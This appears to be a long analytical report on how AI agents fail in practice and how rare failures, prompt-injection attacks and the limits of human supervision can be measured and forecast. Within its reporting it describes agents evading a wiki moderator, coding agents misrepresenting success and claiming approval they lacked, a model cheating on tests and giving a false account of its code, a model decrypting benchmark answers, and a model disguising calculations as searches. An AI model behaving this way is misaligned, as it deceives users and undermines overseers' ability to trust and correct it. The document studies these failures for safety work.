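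The people harmed aren't always the agent's users. *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (Townsend, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had made between 15,000 and 18,000 edits to a small German wiki over three months, or up to 200 a day. The agents overwhelmed the site and evaded its moderator's attempts to remove their posts. The moderator hadn't chosen to use an agent, so they had no permissions or approval prompts to set that could have prevented the harm.

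### Comparing attacks with accidents

So far, there is much more evidence of damage from agents' own actions than from hostile content. Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed 170 incidents of data loss from one type of agent alone. Unit 42 and Zscaler found working attack pages but no confirmed victims. On this evidence, an employer who could take only one precaution would do better with a good backup than with a filter for planted instructions.

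Part of the gap comes from how people discover harm. A developer whose files disappear during a session with an agent knows roughly when it happened and which program to blame. A company whose agent leaks a customer list may notice nothing, especially if the attacker told the agent not to mention it. If the list later turns up for sale, the company might suspect a stolen password or a dishonest employee before it suspects an instruction to the agent in an email. Al Hasan and Biswas looked only for harm during ordinary use, so their 547 incidents can't show that attacks are rare.

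Accidents should rise roughly in line with the number of tasks agents do, while attacks can stay rare for a long time and then increase suddenly once someone finds a profitable method.

Some safeguards limit the damage from more than one cause. For example, an agent without permission to delete a database can't do so by mistake or on a stranger's orders. But a backup, which can restore deleted data, won't undo the theft of a customer list.

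### Why incident counts don't give a failure rate

Al Hasan and Biswas say that their data can't show how likely an agent is to fail at a task. That would require the total number of failures and the total number of tasks, and both are missing for agents in everyday use. The 547 incidents are only the failures that somebody noticed, reported publicly and described clearly enough for the researchers to confirm.

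Suppose the agents in the study had completed 100 million tasks, a figure chosen only for illustration. If users reported one failure in ten, the 547 reports would represent 5,470 failures, or about one in every 18,000 tasks. If they reported one in 10,000, the same reports would represent 5.47 million failures, or about one in every 18 tasks. The public record would look the same in both cases, even though agents with the lower failure rate might be good enough for many jobs and agents with the higher rate would be dangerous.

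Comparisons between tasks have a similar problem. Bug fixing produced many of the reported incidents, but this may be because people use coding agents mostly to fix bugs. Changes over time are also hard to interpret. The number of failures Al Hasan and Biswas recorded roughly doubled between June and July 2025, but this could have happened because agents became less reliable, more people used them, or users became more willing to complain.

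Reporting is uneven too. Programmers already use GitHub and know how to file an issue there, while an office manager whose agent pays the wrong invoice is more likely to call the bank. Large companies often deal with failures privately, so Al Hasan and Biswas expect their collection to underrepresent those failures. Many of the incidents they collected involve Claude Code, which they attribute to its popularity and busy issue page. The count therefore doesn't show that Claude Code is less safe than a product whose users have nowhere public to complain.

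Many of the organisations that publish evidence have a commercial interest in it. Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler sell protection against the attacks they describe. Palo Alto's Unit 42 wrote that criminals were "actively" weaponising prompt injection, but had evidence only of attempts. Agent developers hold the most complete records of failures, but publishing them could drive customers away. A company that has lost data may also stay silent to protect its reputation. The published findings can still be accurate, but these interests influence which findings reach the public.

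Incident databases can add errors of their own. *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public incident monitor, covers the two campaigns Zscaler reported. Its summary, which is labelled as AI-generated, states that the attacks caused financial losses. Mascellino reported no such losses, and SC Media reported that no payment to the wallet matched the amount the page had requested. A count of successful thefts based on the database would therefore include an unconfirmed one.

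### What would supply a rate

Developers would first have to publish how many tasks their agents complete, broken down by what the agents are allowed to do, because a single total would hide the different risks of reading a document, changing a file and making a payment. They would also have to use a fixed definition of failure and state which version of the agent was running. Anthropic's figure for how often Fable 5.1 worked around a restriction comes closest to meeting these requirements, but it covers only one kind of failure during use by the company's own staff, and it counts single responses instead of tasks.

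To find the failures that users miss, independent reviewers could check a random sample of tasks from start to finish. If one task in 10,000 failed, a sample of 100,000 would contain about ten failures, enough for a rough estimate of the failure rate. If one task in a million failed, finding ten failures would require checking about ten million tasks, which is too many for people to read.

Reviewers could estimate the number of rarer failures by comparing two independent sources, much as biologists estimate fish populations by marking and recapturing fish. Suppose users report 200 failures and an automated monitor finds 300, including 30 that users also reported. The monitor has found 15 per cent of the failures users reported. If it finds the same share of all failures, the total is about 2,000. The true total would be higher if users and the monitor tend to miss the same hard-to-notice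 failures, such as the oversized database.

Victims of attacks have reasons to keep them secret, so attacks would need a further arrangement, such as a confidential reporting system that lets a company describe what happened without being publicly named. Reports should include attacks that a safeguard blocked, to show how often criminals try. They should also record what the agent had read before it acted, so that investigators can tell an attack from an accident. The reports would need careful protection, since agents' records have been stolen from Cursor.

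### Is the harm small, or only beginning?

A sceptic can point out that the known harm is tiny compared with the amount of work agents do. Programmers used agents to draft 110 million pull requests in September 2026, while Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed 547 failures over many months. These figures cover different products and dates, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. But if agents regularly destroyed people's work, their use would probably not have grown so quickly. The evidence on attacks supports the sceptic even more strongly. Google found mostly pranks and experiments, and Khodayari and colleagues found only 13 injections that tried to steal data. Unit 42 acknowledged that the manipulation seen in practice was milder than the attacks researchers had demonstrated.

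However, the growth in use is weak evidence about rare disasters, because most users will never have experienced one. We also don't know how often people doing the same work delete databases or order the wrong cloud service, so even an exact rate for agents wouldn't show whether they are worse than the staff they assist.

The main counterargument is that criminals have only begun to attack agents. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents can now do more for an attacker and criminals can use agents to automate their own work. The security company Forcepoint published evidence of real attacks in the same week as Google, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. If attacks in the malicious category kept growing by 32 per cent every three months, they would triple in a year. But that assumes one short trend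 will continue, and three times as many crude attacks might still produce few victims.

*Notes from Underground*, a report by the security company Proofpoint, says that criminals are also developing prompt injection tools and advertising them on closed forums. The company expects attackers to start hiding instructions in calendar invitations, which an office agent may read without its user opening them. The advertisements don't prove that the tools work, and some may be scams. But a working tool would let buyers carry out an attack without knowing how to write one.

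The sceptic's case is strongest for attacks on public web pages up to early 2026, where two large scans found little serious crime. It is weaker for mail and shared files, which nobody has scanned on a comparable scale. Accidents are a concern regardless of what criminals do next. Users have already lost data and money to them, and more tasks will bring more losses unless the failure rate falls at least as fast as use grows.

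## Can failures be found before wide release?

Tests of ordinary size can't directly measure how often an agent's rare failures will occur, but researchers have found ways to forecast some of them before wide release. In June 2026 OpenAI published forecasts of how often its models would misbehave in chat, alongside the rates it measured after release. Half the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the measured rates. No method yet does as well for long office tasks, for uses nobody has tried or for attackers who adapt.

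### What a clean test proves

Suppose a developer runs an agent on m tasks and sees no failures. If each task has an independent chance p of failing, the probability of a clean result is (1 − p)^m. By the usual 95 per cent standard, the highest failure rate that remains plausible is the one that would produce a clean result only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^m = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives m × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/m. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

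| Tasks completed without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in 10 million tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3%, or 1 in 333 | 30,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 700,000 | 1 in 233,000 | 43 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 |

Passing a test puts an upper limit on an agent's failure rate but doesn't provide an estimate of the rate itself. An agent that passes 1,000 tasks may fail once in 400 tasks or never, and the test can't show which. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million would take three million tasks without a failure. At half an hour per task, that would be about 170 years of running time, so the developer would have to run thousands of copies at once.

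The rule also holds only if the test tasks resemble the ones people will assign, the agent behaves in the test as it would at work, and somebody notices every failure.

### Forecasting from near misses

A test that finds no failures can still help predict them, because some tasks come closer to failure than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these near misses to forecast failures across a much larger number of tasks.

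A query's elicitation probability is the share of responses that would show an unwanted behaviour if the model answered the same query repeatedly. A model that refuses a dangerous request once might still comply once in 10,000 attempts. Two queries that both got a safe answer in testing can therefore carry very different risks. Much of the danger after release comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger set of queries will probably include some with even higher ones.

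To predict how bad the worst will be, the researchers convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher probability still gives a higher score, but the riskiest queries now tend to follow a straight line. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, the line is log S(ψ) = aψ + b. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record events, gives some reason to expect this pattern. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. Among n queries, the worst should score about as high as the level that only one query in n exceeds, so they set S(ψ) to 1/n and solve for the forecast:

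ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The riskiest makes the model fail once in 10,000 attempts, and the tenth riskiest once in a million. If the line passes through both points, every tenfold increase in queries divides −log p by 1.5, where p is the failure probability of the riskiest query. That probability rises from 10^−4 among 1,000 queries to about 10^−2.7 among 10,000 and 10^−1.8 among 100,000. The developer should therefore expect the riskiest of 100,000 queries to fail about once in 60 attempts, even though the riskiest query in the test failed only once in 10,000.

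Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used small sets of queries to forecast the highest probability in much larger sets, then checked the forecasts. When they went from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 per cent across all the sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, while those from a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores were too low 72 per cent of the time. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release something dangerous.

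If a forecast of 50 failures a day is off by up to a factor of ten, the actual number could be anywhere from five to 500. The forecast would still help a developer who otherwise knew only that no failures had appeared in testing.

The team also tested whether models would choose to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy themselves elsewhere. The forecasts of the worst case were off by 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. But the models only had to pick one of two written answers, which is very different from working through a mailbox. To use the method on an agent, a developer would have to run each task many times to measure its probability of failure, which would be expensive for long tasks.

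### When the forecast is too low

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down. The prediction will be wrong if the deep water doesn't follow that pattern, for example because a cold spring feeds it.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) works out mathematically when this happens. Random variation among the ten highest scores usually makes the forecast too high, which is the safer error. The forecast can be too low if the risk of the worst queries rises faster than the straight line, or if the test lacks a rare and dangerous kind of query that people will send after release.

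They used a game in which a model must keep a password secret to show how a test can miss a kind of attack. About 0.32 per cent of the prompts were much stronger attacks than the rest. A test of 44 prompts has an 87 per cent chance of including none of these, while a test of 891 has a 94 per cent chance of including at least one. If the test has none, its ten highest scores come only from the weaker attacks. Similarly, a developer could test an agent on invoices from 900 suppliers but miss the one supplier that prints instructions for its own accounting software on every page, and so learn nothing about how the agent handles that supplier's invoices.

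The researchers had the same problem with real conversations. They took toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older ChatGPT models, and forecast the highest probability, across the prompts, that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast from 250 test prompts was about 60 times too low for 2,050 others. Jones and colleagues may have had better results partly because a model wrote all their queries about a given substance from one instruction, which made the queries more alike than real people's.

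Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their worst failures become easier to forecast. In the password game, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. The final method blocks changes that would make the model riskier. When they left out this safeguard, the forecast improved, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11 per cent to more than 50 per cent. They tested the method on models with at most 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and on a simulated agent moving around a grid.

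### Measuring rare answers with fewer samples

A test that runs each request once can also miss a failure on a request it includes. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests when it answered each one once, using its most likely wording. When it answered each one 10,000 times, with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them.

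Nobody can afford 10,000 runs of every request, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They changed the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that fails more often, collected answers from it and corrected for the difference. If the unsafe version was 200 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as only 1/200 of a failure. For k answers from the unsafe version, the estimate is:

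risk = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × p_original(x) / p_unsafe(x)

Here x is an answer, h(x) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and the two probabilities are each version's chance of writing it. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to measure a risk near one in 10,000.

Innocent changes in wording could shift that risk by several orders of magnitude, so an exact figure for one wording of a request is a poor guide to how the model will handle other users' wordings. A developer would need to estimate the risk for many wordings and then extrapolate to untested ones, as Jones and colleagues do. Angell's team found that its own estimates were good enough for this kind of extrapolation.

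Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), blend a model with a less safe version in different proportions. They measure how often the blends fail, then extend the trend to estimate how often the original model fails. The method needed up to 30 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to identify the requests on which a small model, Qwen 3 4B, occasionally failed. The trend was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but they warn that it may not be in other settings.

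These methods suit developers better than outside testers because they require access to the model's internals or its exact output probabilities. They may also be hard to apply to agents. Importance sampling weights each answer by a product over all its tokens, so over a long task a few runs with very large weights could dominate the estimate.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The methods above depend on someone choosing which failure to look for and which requests might cause it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes the requests from users' own conversations. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model and removes identifying information. It cuts each conversation off after a user's message and has the unreleased model write the next response. One automated system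 searches the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour, and others count the known kinds. OpenAI uses the resulting rates as forecasts for the new model and can check them by repeating the counts on real conversations after release.

The company tested this on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and lying about tool use. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. The largest errors could be roughly ten times bigger.

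In the full study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), the simulation helped most with kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. It correctly predicted whether these would become more or less common 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. This comparison covers only content that OpenAI forbids, because the existing test doesn't measure other kinds of misbehaviour.

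However, a much simpler forecast for GPT-5.4, which assumed that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the last one, did surprisingly well. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but no better on average. It was more accurate in eight of the 11 cases where behavior had changed, which are the cases a developer most needs to know about.

OpenAI's summary describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as registered in advance. Williams and colleagues explain that they registered a first set before the release, then improved the simulation and replaced the forecasts six weeks later, before anyone on the team had looked at the results. Waiting to look protects against fitting the forecasts to the results, but the people who decided to release GPT-5.4 didn't have the revised forecasts.

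The simulation would also have caught the one new kind of misalignment that OpenAI knows of in this ChatGPT traffic. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". OpenAI's automated search found this behaviour when researchers later simulated GPT-5.1's release. However, this is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common.

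Calculator hacking also had the worst forecast for GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The researchers traced most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real product, some of which they have since fixed. They calculate that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

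OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure just below that rate would occur almost 50 times in 10 million messages. The threshold for ruling out unknown kinds of failure is higher. In a sample of about 700,000 responses, the researchers assumed that their search would find a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. The resulting threshold was about one in 35,000, nearly seven times the rate that the rule of three gives for a sample of that size.

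The sample also leaves out much of the work that agents do. The researchers excluded company accounts, Codex, software that uses the models through OpenAI's programming interface, and any conversation with an attached file. An office manager's request that an agent check an attached invoice, for example, would not be included.

### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent's task is harder to replay than a chat because the agent takes actions as well as writing text. If it used its real tools during the replay, it could email a supplier a second time or delete a file that somebody still needs. The mailbox will also have changed since the original task, so the agent wouldn't face the same situation.

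OpenAI therefore had a second language model imitate the tools. It tried this on about 120,000 records of its own employees' work with Codex, using tasks originally done with GPT-5.4 to simulate the newer GPT-5.5. The second model could see the original record, so it could return the same result if the new agent made the same call. It also had a copy of the code from the time of the task, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and read-only access to some online services.

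To measure realism, Williams and colleagues showed another copy of GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending to the same task and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6 per cent of the time when the imitator had no aids and 49.5 per cent of the time when it had all of them, which is about what guessing would produce. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself, it misbehaved about as often as it had in real use. This is good evidence that the simulated tools were realistic, but it doesn't test a forecast for a new model.

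Coding is a favourable case because a developer can save an exact copy of the code. No one can copy the suppliers, customers and colleagues who might reply to an office agent's emails. The original record also helps less when the new agent acts differently from the old one. This is a particular problem when testing for overreach. If the accounts system refused a payment and the new agent unexpectedly looked for a saved password, the imitator would have to invent what the agent found.

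### Models that recognise tests

A test can give misleading results if the model recognises it and changes its behaviour. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own work, it classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of those from traditional tests as tests. Common clues were exam-style questions and requests for a file with a name such as "solution.py". It classified only 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones as tests, so replaying real conversations removes most of the clues.

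*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, examines long agent tasks involving warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six models studied made the safe choice less often in tests than in comparable real use, although one might expect a model to behave better when it thinks somebody is checking. The gap was largest for the models that most often misidentified what the test was measuring. For example, a model that mistakes a test of caution for one of programming skill might ignore a warning in order to finish the job.

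Telling the models that they were in a test did not significantly change their results, but telling them what the test measured did. Their results moved substantially in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was false.

A small experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 fits this finding. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a blogger gave the model a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent after the blogger added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, going from 57 to 53 per cent. The added line revealed what the benchmark measured as well as that it was a test. The blogger calls the work tentative, and the comparison covers one task, but a developer who relied on the 7 per cent figure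 would underestimate cheating almost fivefold.

The same experiments show how hard it can be to notice a failure. The blogger at first mistook some reports of cheating by Fable 5.2 for errors by the automated graders, because the model's account of its own code sounded honest. After looking more closely, the blogger found that the account was false.

Tests of ability can also become unreliable when a model recognises them. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model worked out which web-research test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Awareness of being tested seems to affect newer models more. The share of audit transcripts in which this awareness influenced the model's choice rose from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 to 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2, according to cheema.

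Replay avoids these problems only for situations that users have already been in. If no company has yet given an agent access to its entire payroll, developers still have to invent that situation to test what the agent would do, and the model may detect that it is invented.

### Changes in what people ask

Old conversations are a good guide to a new model only if people keep asking for similar things. In OpenAI's study, they more or less did. Replacing GPT-5.2's conversations with GPT-5.4's would have changed the forecasts much less than fixing the simulated environment would have. But the models were successive versions of the same chat product, and Williams and colleagues warn against applying the result to models that can suddenly do much more. Even with one model, the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week than from one model to the next, although changes to OpenAI's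 own instructions may have caused some of this. The researchers suggest using the most recent conversations available.

A small change in how people use an agent can cause failures that tests on past tasks would miss. Suppose nobody lets an agent make payments until a new version arrives, and then one task in 1,000 involves a payment. If the agent gets one payment in 100 wrong, users will see about 100 wrong payments in every 10 million tasks. Replaying last month's tasks before release would not reveal these errors, however many tasks the developer sampled, because none involved a payment. Schwarzer and Niekum prove more generally that two sets of tasks can have almost identical risks by standard statistical measures, yet have worst cases that are arbitrarily far apart once the volume is large enough.

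Use of office agents is changing quickly. OpenAI's agents more than tripled their weekly users in the summer of 2026, and the newer users may well want different things than the programmers who came first did. People also give better agents riskier work, so a successful release can make forecasts from before the release outdated.

### Attackers who respond to the release

A random sample of last month's emails doesn't represent what attackers will send to a new model. Old conversations may contain attacks on the old model, but nobody has yet written the attacks that will work best on the new one. Jones and colleagues studied attackers who don't adapt, and they note that real attackers may change their queries in response to the model. Forecasting the share of attacks that will succeed would require predicting how hard criminals will try and what they will learn.

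Testers can instead measure how much effort a successful attack takes. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government's announcement of the institute's first report on AI trends, states that the institute's experts once needed minutes to find a general way around a model's safety rules. For a later generation of models they needed several hours, about 40 times as long, but they could still get past the protections of every system they tested.

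In these attacks, users tried to get forbidden answers, but the same kind of measurement would also work for attacks that hide instructions in an office worker's mail. An employer could learn from it how much skilled work an attack requires, but not how many attacks to expect per million tasks, because a criminal who has spent several hours finding a method may use it once or a million times.

### Long tasks in live systems

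The most realistic test of an agent would let it work in real systems with real people, but such a test can cause the harm it is meant to prevent, as AISI found when it gave Mythos 5 internet access. The institute then paused its riskiest tests. By October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design, and was able to resume most of its testing.

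Isolated tests are safer, but they remove some of the events that cause trouble, such as a service going down halfway through a task or a colleague changing a file while the agent is editing it. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave, which is one reason they reproduce the failures in the original records.

Some harm also appears too late for a test to catch. The developer with the oversized database learned of the mistake only from a bill six months later. OpenAI's chat study graded one response at a time, and in early experiments, simulating several did not improve the forecasts. Grading single responses may be enough for chat, but an agent's mistake at the tenth step may do no damage until the two-hundredth, so a grader would have to follow the whole task and know what to look for.

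### Which failures can be forecast

Developers can now measure common failures without any special method. For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), researchers at the non-profit Transluce examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In about 2 per cent of them, an agent seriously misrepresented its success, for example by reporting that it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it couldn't convert. In another 2 per cent or so, it evaded oversight, sometimes by claiming approval it didn't have. Each rate represents roughly 170 sessions, with a sampling margin of error of about a third of a percentage point. The sessions came from a public collection and Transluce's own work, so other users' rates may differ. But a preview with 1,000 users would reveal failures this common within days, if anyone checked the agents' reports against their actions.

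For known kinds of misbehaviour in chat, OpenAI's method extends pre-release testing to rates of about one in 200,000. Its estimates are usually within a factor of two or three of the actual rate, but occasionally much further off. The method is better at showing that behaviour is about to change than at giving an exact rate. The version for agents looks promising for coding, where the developer has a copy of everything the agent worked on.

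Below that level, forecasts depend on extrapolation, and researchers have tested the main methods on single answers, multiple-choice questions and small models. They haven't shown that the same curves hold for rare agent failures, such as deleting the wrong folder once in five million tasks. None of these methods can forecast how often a failure will occur if it requires a tool users don't have yet or an attack nobody has invented.

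To test the limits of this method, OpenAI or a competitor could publish forecasts for an office agent before releasing it, including tasks from company accounts, and report the errors afterwards. Releases that add a new tool would be the most useful tests, because assuming that nothing will change should then give poor predictions. Outsiders could check the forecasts if they had a public collection of agent tasks. Such a collection already exists for chat, where forecasts from 100,000 WildChat conversations missed by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's private data.

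Forecasts of very rare failures can also be checked quickly once an agent is in wide use. Suppose a developer uses a million test tasks to forecast that a failure will occur once in 10 million tasks. At 10 million tasks a day, ten days of real use should produce about ten such failures, enough to show whether the forecast was roughly right. But the developer would have to recognise those ten failures among 100 million tasks, and the people who assigned the failed tasks would already have suffered the consequences.

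## Can people supervise agents as their number grows?

People can supervise a growing number of agents only if they stop checking every action. An employer can start another agent in seconds, but the person who approves its actions has no extra time to do so. Wide use weakens supervision more than it weakens any other safeguard, because each new agent takes some of its supervisor's attention away from the others, whereas a better model or tighter permissions protect every agent that has them.

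Suppose one person runs 20 agents, each agent shows 30 approval prompts a day, and each prompt takes 20 seconds to read and answer. That person would spend 3 hours 20 minutes a day on approvals. With 48 agents, approvals would fill an eight-hour day. The agents also sit idle while they wait for answers. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site, describes oversight as the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

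### How people answer approval prompts

Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of prompts if only one in 1,000 were dangerous. How often users refuse dangerous prompts is a better measure of their supervision.

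To measure how often people refuse dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They did coding tasks in an environment built for the study, knowing they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Anthropic's automatic check, auto mode, blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89 per cent). The testers caught six that auto mode missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

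The testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The supervisor of 20 agents would reach the fiftieth prompt after 17 minutes of approving. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) connects this decline to research from the late 1940s, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth found that people watching for rare signals soon begin to miss more of them.

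The testers were not risking their own code, and someone working on a live customer database would probably read more carefully. Anthropic was also promoting the product that did better. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve more than half.

Many users no longer see most permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that pre-approve some commands, and nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

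People are much more demanding when Claude Code shows them a plan for a whole task. They reject 39 per cent of plans, although many of these rejections may reflect preferences about the work rather than safety concerns.

### Do experienced users supervise better or less?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that more experienced users let Claude Code run without manual approval more often. In interactive sessions from people who had signed up since September 2025, users with fewer than 50 sessions did this about 20 per cent of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent.

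Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving every step, which leaves little reason to interrupt, to letting the agent run and stepping in when it goes wrong. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical information or a correction, which suggests that they were following the work. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Fewer interventions can go with better results, though better models may explain both changes.

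A less comforting explanation is that experienced users give agents harder tasks and check them less, so more goes wrong and needs correcting. Some interruptions also had nothing to do with supervision. In 17 per cent of interruptions the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help to continue alone. An interruption prevents harm only if the user notices the problem before the action finishes, and some harmful actions, such as deleting a database, can take seconds.

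Both views can be right about different failures. A programmer may quickly notice that an agent has misunderstood the task but still miss one dangerous command among hundreds. Anthropic's figures are evidence that programmers can notice misunderstandings, but they provide little evidence about whether programmers catch dangerous commands. Researchers could test this directly by planting a harmless imitation of a dangerous action in experienced users' own projects and counting how many people stopped it in time.

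Agents also become harder to supervise as their number grows. A supervisor who divides an hour equally among 20 agents can watch each for three minutes. Outside programming, that may not be enough time to judge an agent's work. Anthropic notes that people can check software by running it, but checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort.

### Reviewing the finished work

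An employer can instead let agents finish and have people review the result. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief had told engineers to double their output with AI. It covers 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

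For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. Reviewers commented on roughly 65, up from 39, but the number that nobody reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that this measure misses many defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. The company may have been right to stop reviewing some simple changes. It had chosen to spend freely on AI tools, so its experience may not be typical.

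People who keep reviewing agents' code seem to become more lenient. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent, and comments on particular lines of code fell by 22 per cent. Over the same months, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell.

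Yu and colleagues favour habit as the explanation for reviewers' leniency, but they did not measure whether the agents' code had improved. They tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the calendar date, and found that experience mattered more. However, each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so this is weak evidence that the code had not improved. If it had, some of the leniency was sensible.

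### Agents that employers don't know about

If only one employee knows that an agent exists, nobody else at the company can review its work. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that promotes security in online services, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January. In the previous year, 82 per cent had discovered agents they hadn't known about, and half of that group had done so more than once. They most often found these agents in internal automation and on language-model platforms.

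The alliance's headline that 82 per cent of companies "have" unknown agents overstates the survey answers, since an agent that someone has discovered is no longer unknown. The alliance also sees a contradiction in the 68 per cent who felt confident they could see their agents, but a company that finds hidden agents may have good reason for confidence. Token Security, a security company that sells tools for finding agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

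Reco's *The State of Agent Security 2026* (2026) uses a different kind of evidence, records of the software companies use. It reports that four in five AI tools ran without oversight from the IT department. The records came from 62 large companies, according to SecurityBrief UK. Reco also sells security software, and its figure covers all AI tools, many of which may only answer questions. Neither source establishes what share of agents is unregistered, but together they make it likely that many employers have unregistered agents.

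Abandoned agents can cause as much trouble as hidden ones. Only 21 per cent of respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance survey had a formal process for retiring agents, so an agent may keep its passwords and permissions long after anyone needs it. If a fault then affected every agent running on the same model, the employer wouldn't know which ones to switch off.

### Asking only about what cannot be undone

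Agents can save people's attention by asking for approval only when an action would be hard to reverse. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its programming interface, Anthropic classified only 0.8 per cent as irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

Suppose the 20 agents make a total of 10,000 tool calls a day. At that rate, their supervisor would get 80 prompts and could answer them in 27 minutes at 20 seconds each. If the supervisor instead spent the original 3 hours 20 minutes, each prompt would get two and a half minutes, enough time to open the invoice and look up the supplier.

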